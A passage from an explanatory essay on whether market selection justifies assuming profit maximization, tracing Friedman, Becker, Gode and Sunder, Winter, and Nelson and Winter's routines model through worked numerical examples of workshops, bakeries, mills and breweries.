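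On this account, economists may replace the real manager with a calculating one because selection has supposedly made the real one's behavior just as good. Hoyningen-Huene adds that predictions are still the final test. His reading explains well why the essay includes the passage on selection, but it also shows how much depends on that passage. As he reports it, the argument for the replacement is that successful managers could not have succeeded unless their behavior matched the rational result. Alchian's lucky gamblers and the £60 workshop are counterexamples, so the argument works only if selection is strong.

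### When random choice gives the same answer

Friedman knew that successful predictions never single out one theory. He wrote that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do, and that economists have to choose among them by some other principle, such as simplicity. This becomes a serious problem when a rival theory fits equally well but implies something quite different about how people behave.

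Gary Becker produced such a rival in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). According to the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists usually derive this law by assuming that each household picks the combination of goods it likes best, but Becker showed that households choosing at random would also obey it on average.

Suppose many households each have £60 to spend on bread at £2 a loaf and cheese at £3 a piece. Each can afford at most 30 loaves or 20 pieces of cheese. If each household picks at random among the combinations that cost exactly £60, all equally likely, the average household buys 15 loaves and 10 pieces of cheese. If bread then rises to £4, the most anyone can buy is 15 loaves, and the average falls to 7.5 loaves.

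Some of this fall happens because the households have become poorer. Becker removed that effect by giving them enough extra income to afford their old average of 15 loaves and 10 pieces of cheese, which now costs £90. With £90, they can buy at most 22.5 loaves, so on average they buy 11.25, still fewer than before. In general, households with income M facing a price p buy between 0 and M/p loaves, and M/2p on average, so a higher price lowers the average by reducing the most they can buy.

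A rational household that always spends half its money on each good would buy exactly these average amounts. Researchers could not distinguish random households from rational ones using data on total bread sales, but they could using records of single households, because a random household will often pick a combination it passed over earlier when it could have afforded it.

Becker also applied the idea to firms, which cannot keep making losses. In the table workshop example, suppose many owners with identical workshops choose their output at random from the quantities that at least cover their costs. At the original costs, these are two to six tables a week, so their average output is four, the same as a maximizer's. The table below compares their average price with the prices that a maximizer and the owner who uses the customary one-third markup would charge.

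| | Maximizer | Random owners, on average | Markup of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | £70 | £70 | £70 |
| Wood and labor fall from £30 to £10 a table | £60 | £60 | £43 |
| Rent rises from £90 to £120 a week | £70 | £70 | £80 |

An economist who predicts that cheaper wood and labor will lower the price of tables will be right about all three kinds of owner, but will learn nothing about how they decide. A rise in rent distinguishes the owner with the markup from a maximizer, but not the random owners, whose average price stays the same as a maximizer's. Their average matches exactly only because the demand line is straight and every table costs the same to make, so profit falls equally on either side of the best output. The random owners differ from maximizers in their profit, which averages £50 at the original costs, when each could be earning £70.

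This gives Friedman some support, since economists who want to know the average price can safely assume maximization here. But the result comes from the limits on what the owners can afford, not from a talent for maximizing or the survival of the best owners. The successful prediction therefore isn't evidence that selection has left only maximizers.

Becker took prices as given. Israel Kirzner objected in *Rational Action and Economic Theory* (1962) that a theory of markets must also explain how prices move toward the level where supply equals demand, and that this requires people who learn from their failed plans.

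### Markets with random traders

Thirty years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of this a market could achieve without any learning. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they ran a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name an asking price at any time, and a trade occurs whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a fixed value for every unit and each seller a fixed cost. A trade between a buyer who values a unit at 120 and a seller whose cost is 70 creates a total gain of 50, whatever the price. A market's efficiency is the total gain from its trades as a percentage of the maximum possible.

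Gode and Sunder set up five markets with different values and costs, and ran each one with three kinds of traders in turn. The first kind were graduate business students trading for themselves. The second were computer programs that picked random prices between 1 and 200, even when the trade would lose them money. The third were programs that also picked random prices, but a buyer could never bid more than the unit was worth to it and a seller could never ask less than the unit's cost.

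| Traders | Efficiency across the five markets |
|---|---|
| Students | 90 to 100 percent |
| Random programs that could make losses | 49 to 90 percent |
| Random programs that could not make losses | 97 to nearly 100 percent |

The programs that could not make losses did about as well as the students, although they had no memory and no aim. Their prices varied more than the students' prices, but within each trading period they tended to move toward the level at which supply equals demand. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs were most likely to trade early, so the range of prices the remaining traders could agree on narrowed. The programs started over in the next period. Gode and Sunder concluded that much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules and from the ban on losses, so the market can partly substitute for the rationality of the people in it.

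This is stronger evidence for the claim about market outcomes than Becker's proof, because prices came out of the trading itself. It is not evidence for market selection, because no program went bankrupt, grew or copied another. The ban on losses also blocked every losing trade in advance, whereas a real firm can lose money for years before it closes. A seller must know the cost of each extra unit to obey such a ban, and many of the businessmen Hall and Hitch interviewed had never tried to estimate it.

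Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found a further limit in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997). They used the probabilities of different bids and asking prices to predict the average price at which random traders would deal, then checked the prediction by simulation. The average was close to the theoretical equilibrium price when the supply and demand curves were roughly mirror images, as they nearly were in several of Gode and Sunder's markets, but it could be far off when the curves had other shapes.

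An extreme case shows why. Suppose five sellers each have one table that cost £50 to make, and ten buyers each value a table at £150. In theory, the buyers compete for the five tables until the price reaches £150. If they instead bid at random, but are not allowed to make a loss, their bids can fall anywhere up to £150 and are usually well below it, so the average price must be lower. Each sale still creates a total gain of £100, whatever the price. Once all five tables have sold, the market is 100 percent efficient, even though the price is too low and the buyers have kept money that theory says should have gone to the sellers.

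High efficiency is therefore weak evidence that prices are right, and Friedman and Machlup mainly wanted the theory to predict prices. Cliff and Bruten then tested programs that learned in a simple way. Each had a target profit margin, which it raised or lowered in response to the latest bids, asking prices and trades. Their prices settled close to the theoretical level even in markets where the purely random traders' prices did not.

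## What must be true for selection to leave only profit maximizers?

Sidney Winter began a doctoral dissertation at Yale in 1959 on Friedman's claim that natural selection justifies the assumption of profit maximization. The finished work, Winter (1964), *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, put the claim to a test that neither Alchian nor Friedman had tried. Winter built simple formal models of an industry and looked for the assumptions under which only maximizers would remain. He later recalled that the answer was sensitive to several issues Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, gives a detailed account of the argument, which amounts to five conditions:

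- Firms keep to stable rules, so that selection has something to act on.
- Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink.
- Some firms maximize profit from the start, or such firms keep entering.
- New firms do not bring the losing rules back.
- Conditions last long enough for the losers to disappear.

### Different rules, same price

Alchian never made clear why firms keep their methods. Winter dealt with this by distinguishing a firm's rule from the actions it leads to. An owner who always sets the price 20 percent above average cost will change the price whenever that cost changes, but the rule stays the same.

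Selection works only if firms' rules last. Suppose every workshop owner picks a new price at random each Monday. An owner who did well at £70 last week is no more likely than anyone else to charge £70 this week, so closing the workshops that lost money doesn't change the average price. In a later article that Tokumaru quotes, Winter wrote that without a causal link between one generation and the next "there could be no natural selection and no evolution". Alchian's travelers met this condition because they picked a road at random but then stayed on it.

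In Winter's model, profitable firms grow, firms with losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry stops changing when every remaining firm breaks even, which Winter called a selection equilibrium. He showed that several rules can lead to the same action at the equilibrium price, and that firms following any of them will survive, even though only one of the rules is to maximize profit.

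Suppose rivals have bid the rent on the table workshops up to £160 a week, so that an owner breaks even only by charging £70 a table. One owner sets marginal revenue equal to marginal cost. Another adds up the cost of making four tables, including the rent, and divides by four. A third always charges £70. The table gives each owner's price, with the weekly profit in brackets.

| Rule | Rent £160, wood and labor £30 a table | Wood and labor fall to £10 | Rent falls to £120 instead |
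|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal revenue equals marginal cost | £70 (£0) | £60 (£90) | £70 (£40) |
| Cost of four tables divided by four | £70 (£0) | £50 (£80) | £60 (£30) |
| Always £70 | £70 (£0) | £70 (£80) | £70 (£40) |

Until costs change, the three workshops have the same prices and accounts, so selection can't separate them. When wood and labor become cheaper, the owner who divides by four cuts her price too far, and the owner with the fixed price doesn't cut it at all. When rent falls, only the owner who divides by four sets the wrong price. A market tests a rule only in the circumstances that occur, so firms that survive a long stable period may respond badly when conditions change.

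Even a firm that responds badly to a change does not close immediately. After the fall in the cost of wood and labor, both of the owners who fail to maximize still earn £80 a week. They will close only if rivals bid the rent up by more than £80 a week and the rent stays that high until their savings run out. Winter therefore concluded that a change in conditions must be large enough, and last long enough, to separate maximizers from firms that follow other rules. He thought it quite uncertain whether real changes meet both conditions.

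Some evidence suggests that experience can make the problem worse. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, which introduces a 2017 journal issue on business strategy, describes William Barnett's research on organizations that learn from competing with each other. Competition improved their performance, but what they learned from it hurt them when conditions changed.

### When profit does not lead to growth

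In Winter's model, firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. Selection therefore favors more profitable firms only if owners reinvest similar shares of their earnings, or if outside investors put more money into more profitable firms.

Outside investment could make selection much stricter. Blume and Easley point out that if markets for investment were complete and all investors had correct expectations, nobody would invest in a firm that did not maximize profit, so the firm would never start producing. If some investors are mistaken, they may fund such a firm, and its survival then depends on how long their own wealth lasts.

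Size can also protect a firm. *Evolutionary Logics* describes Barnett's theory that large organizations have institutional advantages that keep them alive even when they compete poorly, while small ones have to be strong competitors to survive. Barnett predicted that large survivors would therefore put less competitive pressure on their rivals, and his data supported this. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens from the same journal issue, performance depends on both skill and luck. When luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best results increasingly come from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

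### Where the maximizers come from

Selection cannot spread a rule that no firm follows. For survivors to act like maximizers in new conditions too, some owner must have a rule that gives the right price at other levels of rent and cost, so one workshop charging £70 is not enough.

Winter also pointed out that a less profitable type of firm can dominate an industry if enough new firms of that type enter. Suppose new owners learn the trade's customary markup from their former employers. Let x be the maximizers' share of the market, s the gap between their growth rate and everyone else's, and m the share of the market that newcomers with the customary markup take each year from all existing firms in proportion to their size. Then

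dx/dt = sx(1 − x) − mx

The maximizers' market share stops changing at x = 1 − m/s, where s is how much faster they grow than other firms and m is the share of the market taken each year by newcomers that don't maximize profit. If maximizers grow 2 percentage points a year faster and newcomers take 0.5 percent of the market each year, the maximizers end up with 75 percent. They end up with 50 percent if newcomers take 1 percent, and disappear if newcomers take 2 percent or more. Selection is equally strong in all these cases. The result depends on what the newcomers have learned, and if they copied the most profitable firms, entry would help the maximizers.

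### How long selection takes

Without such newcomers, the replicator equation for two types is dx/dt = sx(1 − x), so the ratio of the maximizers' share to everyone else's, x/(1 − x), grows at the steady rate s. For maximizers to go from 1 percent of the market to 99 percent, this ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99. That is a 9,801-fold increase, which takes ln(9801)/s years, or about 9.19/s.

| Maximizers' advantage in yearly growth | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% | Years from 50% to 90% |
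|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 230 | 460 | 110 |
| 5 percentage points | 92 | 184 | 44 |
| 20 percentage points | 23 | 46 | 11 |

Few industries have kept the same products and methods for 460 years. The economist Oliver Williamson, who used the costs of making and enforcing deals to explain how firms are organized, relied on competition to sort efficient arrangements from less efficient ones. In a passage that Tokumaru quotes, he found this plausible over periods of five and ten years. To go from half the market to nine-tenths in ten years, maximizers would have to grow about 22 percentage points a year faster than their rivals. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent in that time would take an advantage of about 92 points.

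These figures assume that a rule spreads only when the firms using it grow. It could spread much faster if other firms copied it, or if competition closed the losers instead of merely slowing their growth. But Carroll and Harrison found in 1994 that competition could take a very long time to settle, even in models they had fitted to evidence on real organizations. *Evolutionary Logics* reports that weaker strategies often kept their place if they had gained a large enough foothold early on.

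### When the ranking reverses

A firm that really maximized profit would change its methods when conditions changed, so it would never fall behind unless working out the best action was expensive. But Friedman allowed that surviving firms might be acting out of habit or by chance, and a habit that is profitable in one period can be unprofitable in the next.

Suppose bakeries with many ovens grow faster while wages are high, and bakeries with many workers grow faster while wages are low. Wages switch between high and low every 30 years, and the gap in growth rates is always 2 percentage points a year. If the bakeries with many ovens have 1 percent of the market when a high-wage period begins, their share rises to 1.8 percent by the end of that period and falls back to 1 percent by the end of the next. The cycle can repeat forever without either type driving out the other.

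If the advantage is 20 points, the market share of the bakeries with many ovens rises to 80 percent before wages fall, and is back at 1 percent by the time wages rise again. Even selection this strong lags behind changes in wages. The bakeries with many workers still hold most of the market for the first 23 years of each high-wage period, and the bakeries with many ovens hold most of it for the first seven years of each low-wage period, so the type less suited to current wages is ahead half the time.

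Reversals also slow selection when the periods are unequal. If a 2-point advantage repeatedly lasts 20 years and then reverses for 10, it averages only two-thirds of a point a year. The favored type would then take about 1,380 years to go from 1 percent to 99 percent.

A third kind of bakery could beat both without ever growing the fastest. Suppose the first two types each grow at 6 percent a year in their good periods and 2 percent in their bad ones, while the third, with a moderate number of workers and ovens, always grows at 5 percent. If all three start with equal shares, the third has about 91 percent of the market after 300 years. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, a paper on evolution in games, likewise warns that evolution does not guarantee "survival of the fittest" when the fittest strategy can vary. It also gives special conditions under which strategies that are never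 the fittest do die out.

As the winning firms grow, they can change the conditions that favored them. At a wage of £12 and a daily cost of £10 an oven, the bakeries with many ovens had costs of £162 a day and the bakeries with many workers had costs of £170. If the expansion of the first type drives the cost of an oven up to £12, both types have costs of £180. At £13 an oven, the bakeries with many workers are cheaper, at £185 against £189. Winter used this kind of feedback to argue that a firm which happens to take the most profitable action may not remain the most profitable once it has grown.

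Edith Penrose had raised a similar difficulty in 1952, and Tokumaru says she strongly influenced Winter's model. She argued that to predict which firms will survive, an economist must account for all the reactions a change sets off, including firms' efforts to alter their own environment. She thought economists knew very little about the later reactions.

### Firms that search only when they are dissatisfied

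Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, proved that under certain assumptions an industry can reach the equilibrium of textbook theory even if its firms do not maximize profit. His firms satisfice, an idea from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. They keep acting the same way as long as the results are good enough, and search for another way only when the results are not.

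Suppose every bakery makes loaves at a cost of £1 each and sells them for £1. A method that costs 90p a loaf exists, but no bakery uses it. Every bakery breaks even and regards that as good enough. If bakeries look for better methods only when they are dissatisfied, none will find the 90p method, and a loaf will remain 10p too expensive.

Now suppose a few bakeries keep trying new methods although they are breaking even. These are the "innovating remnant" of Winter's title. Eventually one of them finds the cheaper method, earns 10p a loaf and expands. The extra bread pushes the price down to, say, 97p, and the other bakeries begin to lose 3p a loaf. Now dissatisfied, they start searching too. Some find the cheaper method, while others shrink or close. The price keeps falling until it reaches 90p, where a market of maximizers would also have settled. At that price no available method earns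 a profit, so no bakery has a reason to expand.

The innovators keep the industry from settling on an inferior method, while the satisficers provide the stability that selection needs by keeping a good method once they have found it. If every bakery changed its method constantly, the 90p method would be lost as often as it was found.

This result supports the claim about market outcomes without requiring the claim about motives. It is also more favorable to Friedman than Winter's earlier work, since a few firms that keep trying new methods can make up for all the others that are content with their current ones. But proving that an industry will eventually reach equilibrium does not show that it will get there soon. If there are 1,000 possible methods, only one costs 90p, and the innovators together try five at random each year, they will need 200 years on average to find it.

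The example also depends on the cheapest method staying the cheapest while the industry changes. Blume and Easley note that the version Winter published with Richard Nelson in 1982 has fixed prices and gives all firms access to the same technology, so one type of firm is the fittest throughout. If innovators keep inventing new methods, the industry may never settle on a final one. Joseph Schumpeter put this kind of innovation at the center of his account of capitalism. In *Competition and Selection*, a reissued encyclopedia entry, Winter (2018) called models of Schumpeterian competition a much better description of the world than static equilibrium models.

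### What counts as maximizing?

In the 1987 edition of the entry, Winter complained that economists had mostly used the selection argument as an informal "crutch" for theories of optimization and equilibrium. Many seemed to know it only from Friedman's essay. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, found that economists still often quoted Friedman but knew Winter's critique less well. He re-examined both in light of newer evolutionary theory and critically discussed the circumstances in which Winter thought selection could favor maximizers.

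Hodgson also argued that it is not obvious what rational or maximizing behavior means when firms are evolving. Suppose one workshop owner earns £70 a week, while another earns £60 because she spends £10 a week trying out new designs. The first makes more profit this year, but the second may make more over 20 years, or may find no design that pays and close in the next slump. An economist could call either of them the maximizer by choosing a different period or a different attitude to risk.

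A loose definition of maximizing can make the claim about survivors impossible to test. Someone could wait to see whether the designs succeed and only then say whether the second owner was maximizing long-run profit. To make the claim testable, economists have to decide what counts as maximizing before they know who survives.

### How much of Friedman's argument remains?

Friedman could have accepted most of Winter's conditions. He regarded the circumstances in which the formula for falling bodies works as part of the hypothesis, and Winter's conditions could likewise be part of the hypothesis that firms maximize profit. Winter similarly thinks a good theory of the firm should specify when economists can safely assume profit maximization, a point he repeated in 2016. But Friedman didn't list such conditions for firms, and without them an economist can't tell whether selection supports the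 assumption in a particular industry.

A better defense is that selection is not the only force pushing firms toward maximizing profit. Most owners want to make money, and they notice large losses and copy successful rivals. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, whose textbook on organizations Tokumaru quotes, argued that inefficient arrangements are likely to disappear because people inside and outside the firm criticize them. If firms correct their worst mistakes in this way, an industry may come close to maximization in much less than 460 years. Winter also grants that self-interest is a powerful force in economic life. However, this defense abandons the boldest part of Friedman's argument, that "anything at all" could determine a firm's behavior, because it assumes that owners are trying to do better and can often tell when they have.

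Paul Krugman offered a different defense in 1996. According to Tokumaru, he called maximization and equilibrium a useful fiction for organizing one's thinking, and observed that evolutionary biologists use it too. That is a good reason to start with a simple model, but not evidence that selection has made the model accurate.

Winter warns against counting easy successes as support for maximization. Economists often say that nobody finds hundred-dollar bills on the sidewalk because someone would already have picked them up. An evolutionary economist expects this too, so the absence of bills does not favor either theory.

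The two theories differ more about how firms respond to something new, and selection supports Friedman's argument least in those cases. If the price of flour has risen and fallen ten times in living memory, bakers who respond badly have had ten chances to lose business. But economists also use profit maximization to predict how firms will respond to a tax that no government has levied before, and no bakery has yet survived or failed because of how it responded to that tax.

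## How did Nelson and Winter model selection among firms that follow routines?

In his early models, Winter gave firms rules that were easy to analyze, with little attention to how real firms behave. Winter recalls that Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, studied closely how firms make decisions but did not model the markets in which those firms compete. Winter wanted to combine the two approaches. He worked on this with Richard Nelson, a colleague at RAND, where Alchian had also worked, and they published their book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, in 1982 (Winter and Nelson, 1982).

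### Routines as a firm's memory

A routine is a regular way of acting or deciding that a firm keeps until something makes it search for another. Nelson and Winter used the word for almost everything a firm does regularly, from running a machine to setting prices and deciding how much to invest. They described routines as the firm's memory. A weaving mill keeps its ability to make cloth because its workers make it every day, each taking cues from the others. Nobody in the mill could write down the whole process, and the official manual may describe something quite different from what people do.

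This was an answer to Alchian's open question of why firms keep their methods. Nelson and Winter added that a routine can act as a truce. The sales and production managers may want different things, but they stop arguing as long as the work goes on in the usual way. Both have a reason to keep the routine, because changing it may restart the argument.

Later experiments gave some support to the idea that groups store knowledge in habits. Winter describes a 1994 experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan in which pairs of people became faster at a cooperative game as they played it repeatedly. The speed they gained depended on how the problem was presented as well as on its logical structure, whereas a perfectly rational pair would make the same choices however the problem was presented. Two people playing a game are very different from a corporation, but the result suggests that a practiced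 group may do badly when a familiar problem appears in an unfamiliar form.

Firms in Nelson and Winter's theory want profit. In Winter's view, the textbook's deepest mistake is to assume that a firm starts with a complete list of the methods it could use. A real firm has to discover or invent its alternatives, and it usually looks for them only when its results are disappointing.

### One model, period by period

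The steps below simplify the book's model of competition through innovation. A firm has K machines. Each machine makes A units of output and costs c to run, including the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so each unit of output costs c/A.

1. **Output.** Each firm runs all its machines and makes AK units.
2. **Price.** The firms' combined output determines the price, according to a fixed demand curve.
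3. **Profit.** Each firm earns the price times its output, minus cK.
4. **Search.** A firm that is dissatisfied with its profit looks for a better method. It may imitate another firm or try to invent something, and either attempt can fail. If it finds a method with a lower unit cost, it uses that method from the next period.
5. **Investment.** Each firm spends its profit on new machines. A firm that makes a loss sells machines, or doesn't replace them, until it has covered the loss. This gives next period's K, and the steps start again.

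In the original model, firms spend money on search whether or not they are satisfied, and they can borrow to invest. The rule that only dissatisfied firms search comes from the book's model of economic growth.

Suppose two mills each have 250 looms, and each loom costs £40 a month to run. One mill weaves five bolts of cloth a month on each loom, at a cost of £8 a bolt. The other weaves four, at £10 a bolt. Customers will buy 2,250 bolts a month at £10 a bolt, and each additional 125 bolts lowers the price by 40p. Looms can be bought or sold for £100 each.

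| | £8 mill, month 1 | £10 mill, month 1 | £8 mill, month 2 | £10 mill, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looms | 250 | 250 | 275 | 250 |
| Bolts of cloth | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,375 | 1,000 |
| Price | £10 | £10 | £9.60 | £9.60 |
| Profit | £2,500 | £0 | £2,200 | −£400 |
| Change in looms | +25 | 0 | +22 | −4 |
| Share of output | 55.6% | 44.4% | 57.9% | 42.1% |

In the first month the £10 mill breaks even. Its owner considers this good enough and doesn't search. The £8 mill buys 25 looms with its profit. The extra cloth lowers the price, so in the second month the £10 mill loses 40p on every bolt and its owner starts searching.

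The third month begins with 297 looms at one mill and 246 at the other. If the £10 mill's search has failed, the price falls to about £9.30 and that mill loses more money. If it has copied its rival, the price falls to about £8.51 and both mills make a profit. Whether the £10 mill closes or copies its rival, the price eventually reaches £8, where customers buy 2,875 bolts, unless somebody invents a better method.

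If the £10 mill does close, the remaining mill is the only seller in town. A profit maximizer with no fear of new competitors would cut output to about 1,440 bolts and charge £12.60. The surviving mill instead keeps running every loom and makes no profit at a price of £8. That is the textbook price for a competitive market, but the mill is not maximizing profit. In the book's version, large firms limit their investment to avoid pushing down the price of what they sell.

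### When the result matches the textbook

Firms break even in both Winter's selection equilibrium and the textbook equilibrium of a competitive industry, but in the textbook equilibrium each firm also takes the best action available. The two equilibria coincide if some firm has or finds the cheapest possible method and its other rules also lead to the best actions at the final price.

Suppose every mill now uses the £8 method, but some run their looms only by day and others run them at night too. Night work adds three bolts a loom, but higher wages raise the cost of those bolts to £10 each. The table shows the monthly profit on each loom.

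| Price of a bolt | Day only (5 bolts for £40) | Day and night (8 bolts for £70) |
|---|---|---|
| £12 | £20 | £26 |
| £10 | £10 | £10 |
| £9 | £5 | £2 |
| £8 | £0 | −£6 |

At £12 the mills that work at night earn more and grow faster. Their growth lowers the price, and below £10 the mills that work only by day do better. When the price reaches £8, the night mills are losing money and the day mills are breaking even, which is the textbook result. But a profit-maximizing mill would work at night whenever the price was above £10. If demand rises again and the price returns to £12, the surviving mills will keep their looms idle at night and forgo £6 a loom.

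Winter and Nelson warned, as Winter had in his earlier work, that the most profitable rule can change with market conditions. A firm whose rule is best at the final price must survive until the price gets there. Suppose that during the boom landlords had charged an extra £22 a loom. At a price of £12, the day mills would have lost £2 a loom, while the night mills made £4. If all the day mills had closed before rents came down, the night mills would have expanded only until the price reached £8.75, where they break even. Cloth would have stayed 75p too expensive until some firm tried stopping work at night.

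The book also distinguishes three ways an industry responds to a change such as a wage increase. Some firms already have rules for responding, such as cutting overtime when it becomes too expensive. Others start losing money and search for methods that use less labor. Meanwhile, firms that already use little labor gain market share. Alchian's bakeries adjusted only in this last way, so the example understates how quickly an industry responds when its firms also change their own methods. These responses will often go in the direction the textbook predicts, but nothing guarantees that they will, or that their combined effect will be the right size.

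### Simulating American economic growth

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow studied why Americans produced about twice as much per hour of work in 1949 as in 1909. He attributed only about an eighth of the increase to workers having more capital, such as machines and buildings, and the rest to technical change, broadly defined. He used a production function, a formula for the most that an economy can produce with given amounts of capital and labor. He also assumed that capital and labor are each paid what they add to output, as they would be if competitive firms maximized profit.

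Nelson, Winter and Schuette tried to produce similar figures without either assumption in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (1976), the research that became the book's chapter on growth. They argued that critics of the standard theory had achieved little because those critics had offered no serious replacement.

Each firm in Nelson and Winter's simulation had one method of production, which needed fixed amounts of labor and capital for each unit of output. A firm that earned at least 16 percent a year on its capital kept its method. Any other firm searched, either among methods similar to its own or among those other firms used, and switched if it found one that was cheaper at the current wage. Firms invested out of their profits, and wages rose as they competed for workers. The starting values roughly matched the American economy in 1909. Nelson and Winter ran the simulation with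 16 combinations of settings, varying how easy it was to innovate, how much firms imitated each other, how much capital cost, and whether searches tended to find labor-saving methods.

Growth raised wages in the simulation, which pushed firms that used a lot of labor below the 16 percent target and made them search. Higher wages also made labor-saving methods more likely to pass the cost test. Capital per worker therefore tended to rise, although no firm had calculated the best combination of capital and labor.

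The economists compared the simulated economy with Solow's figures for output per worker, capital per worker, wages, capital's share of income and the level of technology. The simulated figures were roughly the same size as Solow's and had similar long-run trends, but they did not match the year-to-year changes. The model had no slumps caused by falling demand, so it could not have reproduced the Depression. A standard production function fitted the simulated data very closely, even though the simulated economy had no such function.

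This last result matters most for the debate about profit maximization because it shows that a production function can describe an economy well even when its firms do not maximize. A good fit is therefore not evidence that they do. The match with Solow's data supports the evolutionary theory itself much less, because the simulation's starting values were chosen to resemble the American economy, long-run trends are easier to match than turning points, and Solow's theory could also account for the same history. Winter's warning against counting easy successes as support for a theory applies to this simulation too.

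### Simulations and free parameters

A simulation shows what happens with a particular set of numbers, but not necessarily why, or what would happen with other numbers. In a review of this kind of work, Windrum explains that economists turned to simulation because they could not solve complex models with the usual mathematics. In their book, Nelson and Winter also analyze simpler models mathematically as Markov processes, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the industry's current state. Silverberg and Verspagen credit Nelson and Winter with turning ideas that economists had discussed since the nineteenth century into formal theory.

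The number of adjustable settings is a more serious problem. Even the example of the two mills requires a demand curve, a price for looms, a rule about how much profit to reinvest, a level of profit that counts as good enough, and a chance that imitation will succeed. An economist can make the £10 mill survive or close by choosing the last of these. With a 50 percent chance of copying its rival each month, the mill will take two months on average and lose only a few looms. With a 1 percent chance, it will take 100 months on average, by which time it will have less than one loom left.

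Orthodox models also depend on choices, such as what firms know and what form the production function takes, but that doesn't help anyone decide which settings are realistic. Winter and Nelson later worked with Franco Malerba and Luigi Orsenigo on a better answer, basing models on the histories of particular industries, such as computers. A model of one industry has to get more details right. But the modelers already know the history they are trying to reproduce, so a convincing test would have to use an industry or period not used to build the model.

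### Did the theory stay too close to orthodoxy?

Some economists have complained that Nelson and Winter changed too little, the opposite of the orthodox complaint. Thorstein Veblen, an American economist who called for an evolutionary economics in 1898, wanted to explain how institutions such as markets and corporations develop. Jo (2020), in *A Veblenian Critique of Nelson and Winter's Evolutionary Theory*, argues that their theory protects standard economics instead of replacing it.

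Jo points out that firms in the theory adapt to a market whose rules stay fixed, whereas real corporations work hard to change those rules and control competition. The theory also keeps equilibrium and treats uncertainty as known probabilities. Jo repeats Philip Mirowski's 1983 objection about the demand curve. Winter and Nelson assume that people buy less when the price rises, but do not say why. If the reason is that consumers choose what they like best, the theory relies on maximization after all.

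Mirowski's objection is not hard to answer, because Becker showed that households choosing at random also buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. In *Theorizing About Economic Change*, Nelson made his own complaint about equilibrium in orthodox theory, suggesting that Marshall would still find something static about the equilibria in modern growth theory, even though their quantities change over time.

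Winter's main reply, in a 2014 passage that Jo quotes, is that many conclusions of orthodox economics are valid in practice, and that evolutionary economists should explain why. He compared orthodox theory to Newton's physics, which engineers can use to build bridges even though it is wrong. This seems the right approach to the question of whether selection produces the same results as maximization. A fair test has to put firms that maximize and firms that follow routines in the same market, and if a theory changed everything at once, we could not tell which change mattered.

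Jo's point about fixed rules is harder to dismiss. If the £10 mill could persuade the town council to restrict its rival's output, it might survive without cutting its costs or copying anyone. The five steps above don't allow for this. In his 2016 essay, Winter stresses how much governments and universities influence the technologies available to firms, and notes the American government's role in developing computers, semiconductors and drugs. But he is describing a richer world than that of the 1982 models, and he doesn't show that selection among firms would work the same way there.

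### Winter's verdict, and later models

More than 30 years later, Winter judged that the project had influenced research on management, technology and organizations more than it had influenced economics. He thought mainstream economists had hardly engaged with the argument. He wrote that he would gladly debate Friedman's method, but did not know where to find an opponent. He compared some mainstream theory to chess, which is demanding and competitive but matters little to anyone who isn't playing.

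The theory succeeded in management research partly because of the idea of dynamic capabilities, a firm's ability to change what it does as its circumstances change. Winter's example is the chipmaker Intel, which for decades brought out a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months. Although each generation was new, Intel had developed new chips many times before. A firm can therefore have a routine for innovating, and doesn't have to wait for disappointing results before it searches for improvements. It still has to pay for that work out of the profit on its current products, and Winter thinks this favors large firms and those with loyal customers.

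Winter also criticized research within his own tradition. Some models describe how an organization solves problems and learns, while others describe markets in which firms follow simple routines. He found the two kinds of model "weakly joined". He thought a model firm's ability to think should help it design and revise its routines, but the firms in most market models can do little more than search when dissatisfied. He saw promise in models in which several people with limited information make a firm's decisions, and the firm can still compete sensibly with others like it. Other economists have added Keynesian ideas about demand, which the 1982 models largely left out.

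Adding learning to selection creates a new difficulty, because firms can fail before they finish learning. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by Daniel Levinthal and Hart Posen (2007), who called selection myopic and studied how well it works when firms are still adapting. Suppose one mill makes small repairs to its looms and quickly reduces its costs from £8 to £7.50 a bolt, but can't reduce them further. Another starts redesigning its looms, which will raise its costs to £9 for two years and then cut them to £6. If the price is £8 and the second mill has only enough savings to cover one year of losses, it will close before it can make the cheaper cloth.

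## Can competition favor firms that do not maximize profit?

The mill that redesigned its looms would have won if it had had more savings. But a firm that maximizes profit can also lose for reasons that more time and money would not fix. In a market with few sellers, a firm can gain on a rival by doing something that lowers its own profit but lowers the rival's profit more. And when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an inferior one that gets ahead early may stay ahead permanently.

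### Giving up profit to gain on a rival

Suppose a town has two breweries that make identical beer at a cost of £30 a barrel. If together they produce Q barrels a week, the price in pounds is 120 − Q. When each makes 30 barrels, the price is £60 and each earns a profit of £900 a week. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, since a brewery that makes q barrels while its rival makes 30 earns q(60 − q), which is highest when q is 30. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium, the textbook prediction for two profit-maximizing sellers that each choose how much to produce.

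Suppose one owner raises output to 45 barrels. The table shows what happens if the rival stays at 30, cuts to 22.5 (its most profitable reply), or also makes 45.

| Aggressive brewery's barrels | Rival's barrels | Price | Aggressive brewery's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | £60 | £900 | £900 |
| 45 | 30 | £45 | £675 | £450 |
| 45 | 22.5 | £52.50 | £1,012.50 | £506.25 |
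| 45 | 45 | £30 | £0 | £0 |

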